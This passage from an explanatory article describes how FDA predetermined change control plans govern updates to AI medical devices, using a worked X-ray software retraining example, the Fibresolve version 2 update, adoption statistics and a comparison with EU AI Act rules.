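- On the new machine, it correctly clears at least 80% of well-placed tubes (its specificity).
- On machines from A and B, it still detects at least 85% of misplaced tubes.

A model can reach a threshold by luck, so this plan applies each threshold to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval instead of the measured rate. For a measured rate p on n images, the lower limit is roughly

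```
p − 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

The manufacturer retrains the model for maker C's machine and later for maker D's.

| Criterion | Retraining for maker C | Retraining for maker D |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the new machine: lower limit at least 85% | 455 of 500 (91.0%); lower limit 88.5% | 460 of 500 (92.0%); lower limit 89.6% |
| Specificity on the new machine: lower limit at least 80% | 860 of 1,000 (86.0%); lower limit 83.8% | 850 of 1,000 (85.0%); lower limit 82.8% |
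| Sensitivity on machines from A and B: lower limit at least 85% | 450 of 500 (90.0%); lower limit 87.4% | 435 of 500 (87.0%); lower limit 84.1% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The second retraining works well on maker D's machine but makes the model worse on the older ones. The manufacturer has to record the failure and must not release the update. The measured 87% is still above 85%, but the manufacturer fixed the criterion before it knew the result and can't relax it afterwards.

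FDA allows a new test if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan, as might be the case if a faulty transfer damaged some test images. Unlimited attempts would make the threshold meaningless. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the first criterion. If the manufacturer tried 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. If the manufacturer instead reused one set of images, developers would gradually learn what is in it, so FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

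### What the manufacturer records and tells users

FDA expects the manufacturer to produce and keep the information it would otherwise have submitted. For maker C's machine, the record would include the data, the retraining method, the three test results, the approval and the analysis showing the change fits the plan. For maker D's machine, it would include the failed result and the decision not to release.

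The quality rules cited in the 2024 guidance require manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after its release. A new rule based on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect on 2 February 2026, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall.

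FDA can inspect these records at the manufacturer, but it does not review each update before release. If the manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made. FDA does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate.

Users learn about updates mainly from the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. FDA recommends that it say the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After the first retraining, the manufacturer would update the labelling to list maker C's machine as compatible, give the device's current performance and describe the data behind the change. The labelling should not mention maker D's machine, because describing an unreleased change could mislead users. FDA also asks whether users can refuse an update and whether the manufacturer has criteria for restoring an earlier version.

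### Changes outside the plan

A plan has to keep the device within its intended use. Training the X-ray software to recognise a collapsed lung as well would require a new application, even if the software used the same images and the new function was just as accurate. FDA gives similar examples for software that analyses skin lesions. A plan to support more smartphones with ordinary cameras doesn't cover heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use without a doctor.

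A listed change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to establish the correct answers using a different method from the agreed one. That company needs a new application too.

Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop sales. FDA will consider plans for models that update automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far the models can change.

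### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for changing it. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

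*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the system on the same 300 patients. The plan had specified in advance that the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity or specificity must not include a loss of 10 percentage points or more.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
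| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed the test easily. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, three more than version 1, and wrongly flagged three fewer of the other 217. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the test is good evidence that the update did no serious harm but weak evidence that it helped.

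The margin was generous, because a drop in sensitivity from 41% to 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 had found. The plan also required version 2 to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, but a sensitivity of 31% would still meet the first target. Small permitted losses could also add up over several updates if the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it. FDA therefore recommends testing every new version against the original device as well.

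The research team, which included IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the patients from version 1's main study, who came from two US centres. Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but it does not show how version 2 performs on new patients elsewhere.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

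*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. Both counts could be right if about two-thirds of the 43 plans date from that year, but the studies may also have selected devices or identified plans differently.

Dabek and colleagues also checked how much about each plan was public:

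| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the device's interface, 30% contacted users directly and 18% used release notes. Some used more than one method.

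These figures measure whether an element was reported, not how much detail the public received. FDA recommends publishing a summary of the tests and performance requirements, but lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An outsider who doesn't know the thresholds can't tell whether a later version met them.

### The EU's rules on planned changes and records

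The EU's AI Act also allows some changes in advance. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices with AI, must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment if the provider later makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not require a new assessment.

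For the X-ray software, a provider could therefore describe the planned retraining and its thresholds in the documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. The concept of "substantial modification" also has no equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

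A proposed reform would also add predetermined change control plans to the device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that the plans would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative devices. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

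The AI Act requires two kinds of records for high-risk systems, event logs and technical documentation. The systems must automatically log events while they run, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. They must keep the technical documentation, which describes relevant changes over the system's life, for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a patient complains about a scan from two years ago, the manufacturer should still be able to show which changes it had made before the scan, but may have deleted the log of how the software handled it.

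In the Act's original text, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028, so manufacturers should use the date in the Act as amended in 2026.

### Faster improvement and weaker scrutiny

The main argument for advance approval is that a model left unchanged can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the surgeons' society SAGES argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements to surgical AI. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that such improvements could previously take years to reach patients. These claims are plausible, but neither source measured how much time a plan saves or whether patients did better.

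Critics can point out that the manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. FDA has reviewed the method but not the result, so a careless or false test might go unnoticed until an inspection or until patients are harmed. Reports of harm may not reveal the problem either. *AEGIS* notes that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. The National Health Council, which represents patients, accepts that plans can help but wants more safeguards.

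Advance approval strengthens scrutiny in one respect, because the FDA sees the thresholds before anyone knows the results. This protects patients only if the thresholds are strict enough and the manufacturer reports its failures honestly.

Recalls show that ordinary FDA review misses faults too. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study did not compare devices with and without plans. At the same rate, about three of the 43 devices with plans would have a recall, too few to show whether plans make devices safer or more dangerous.
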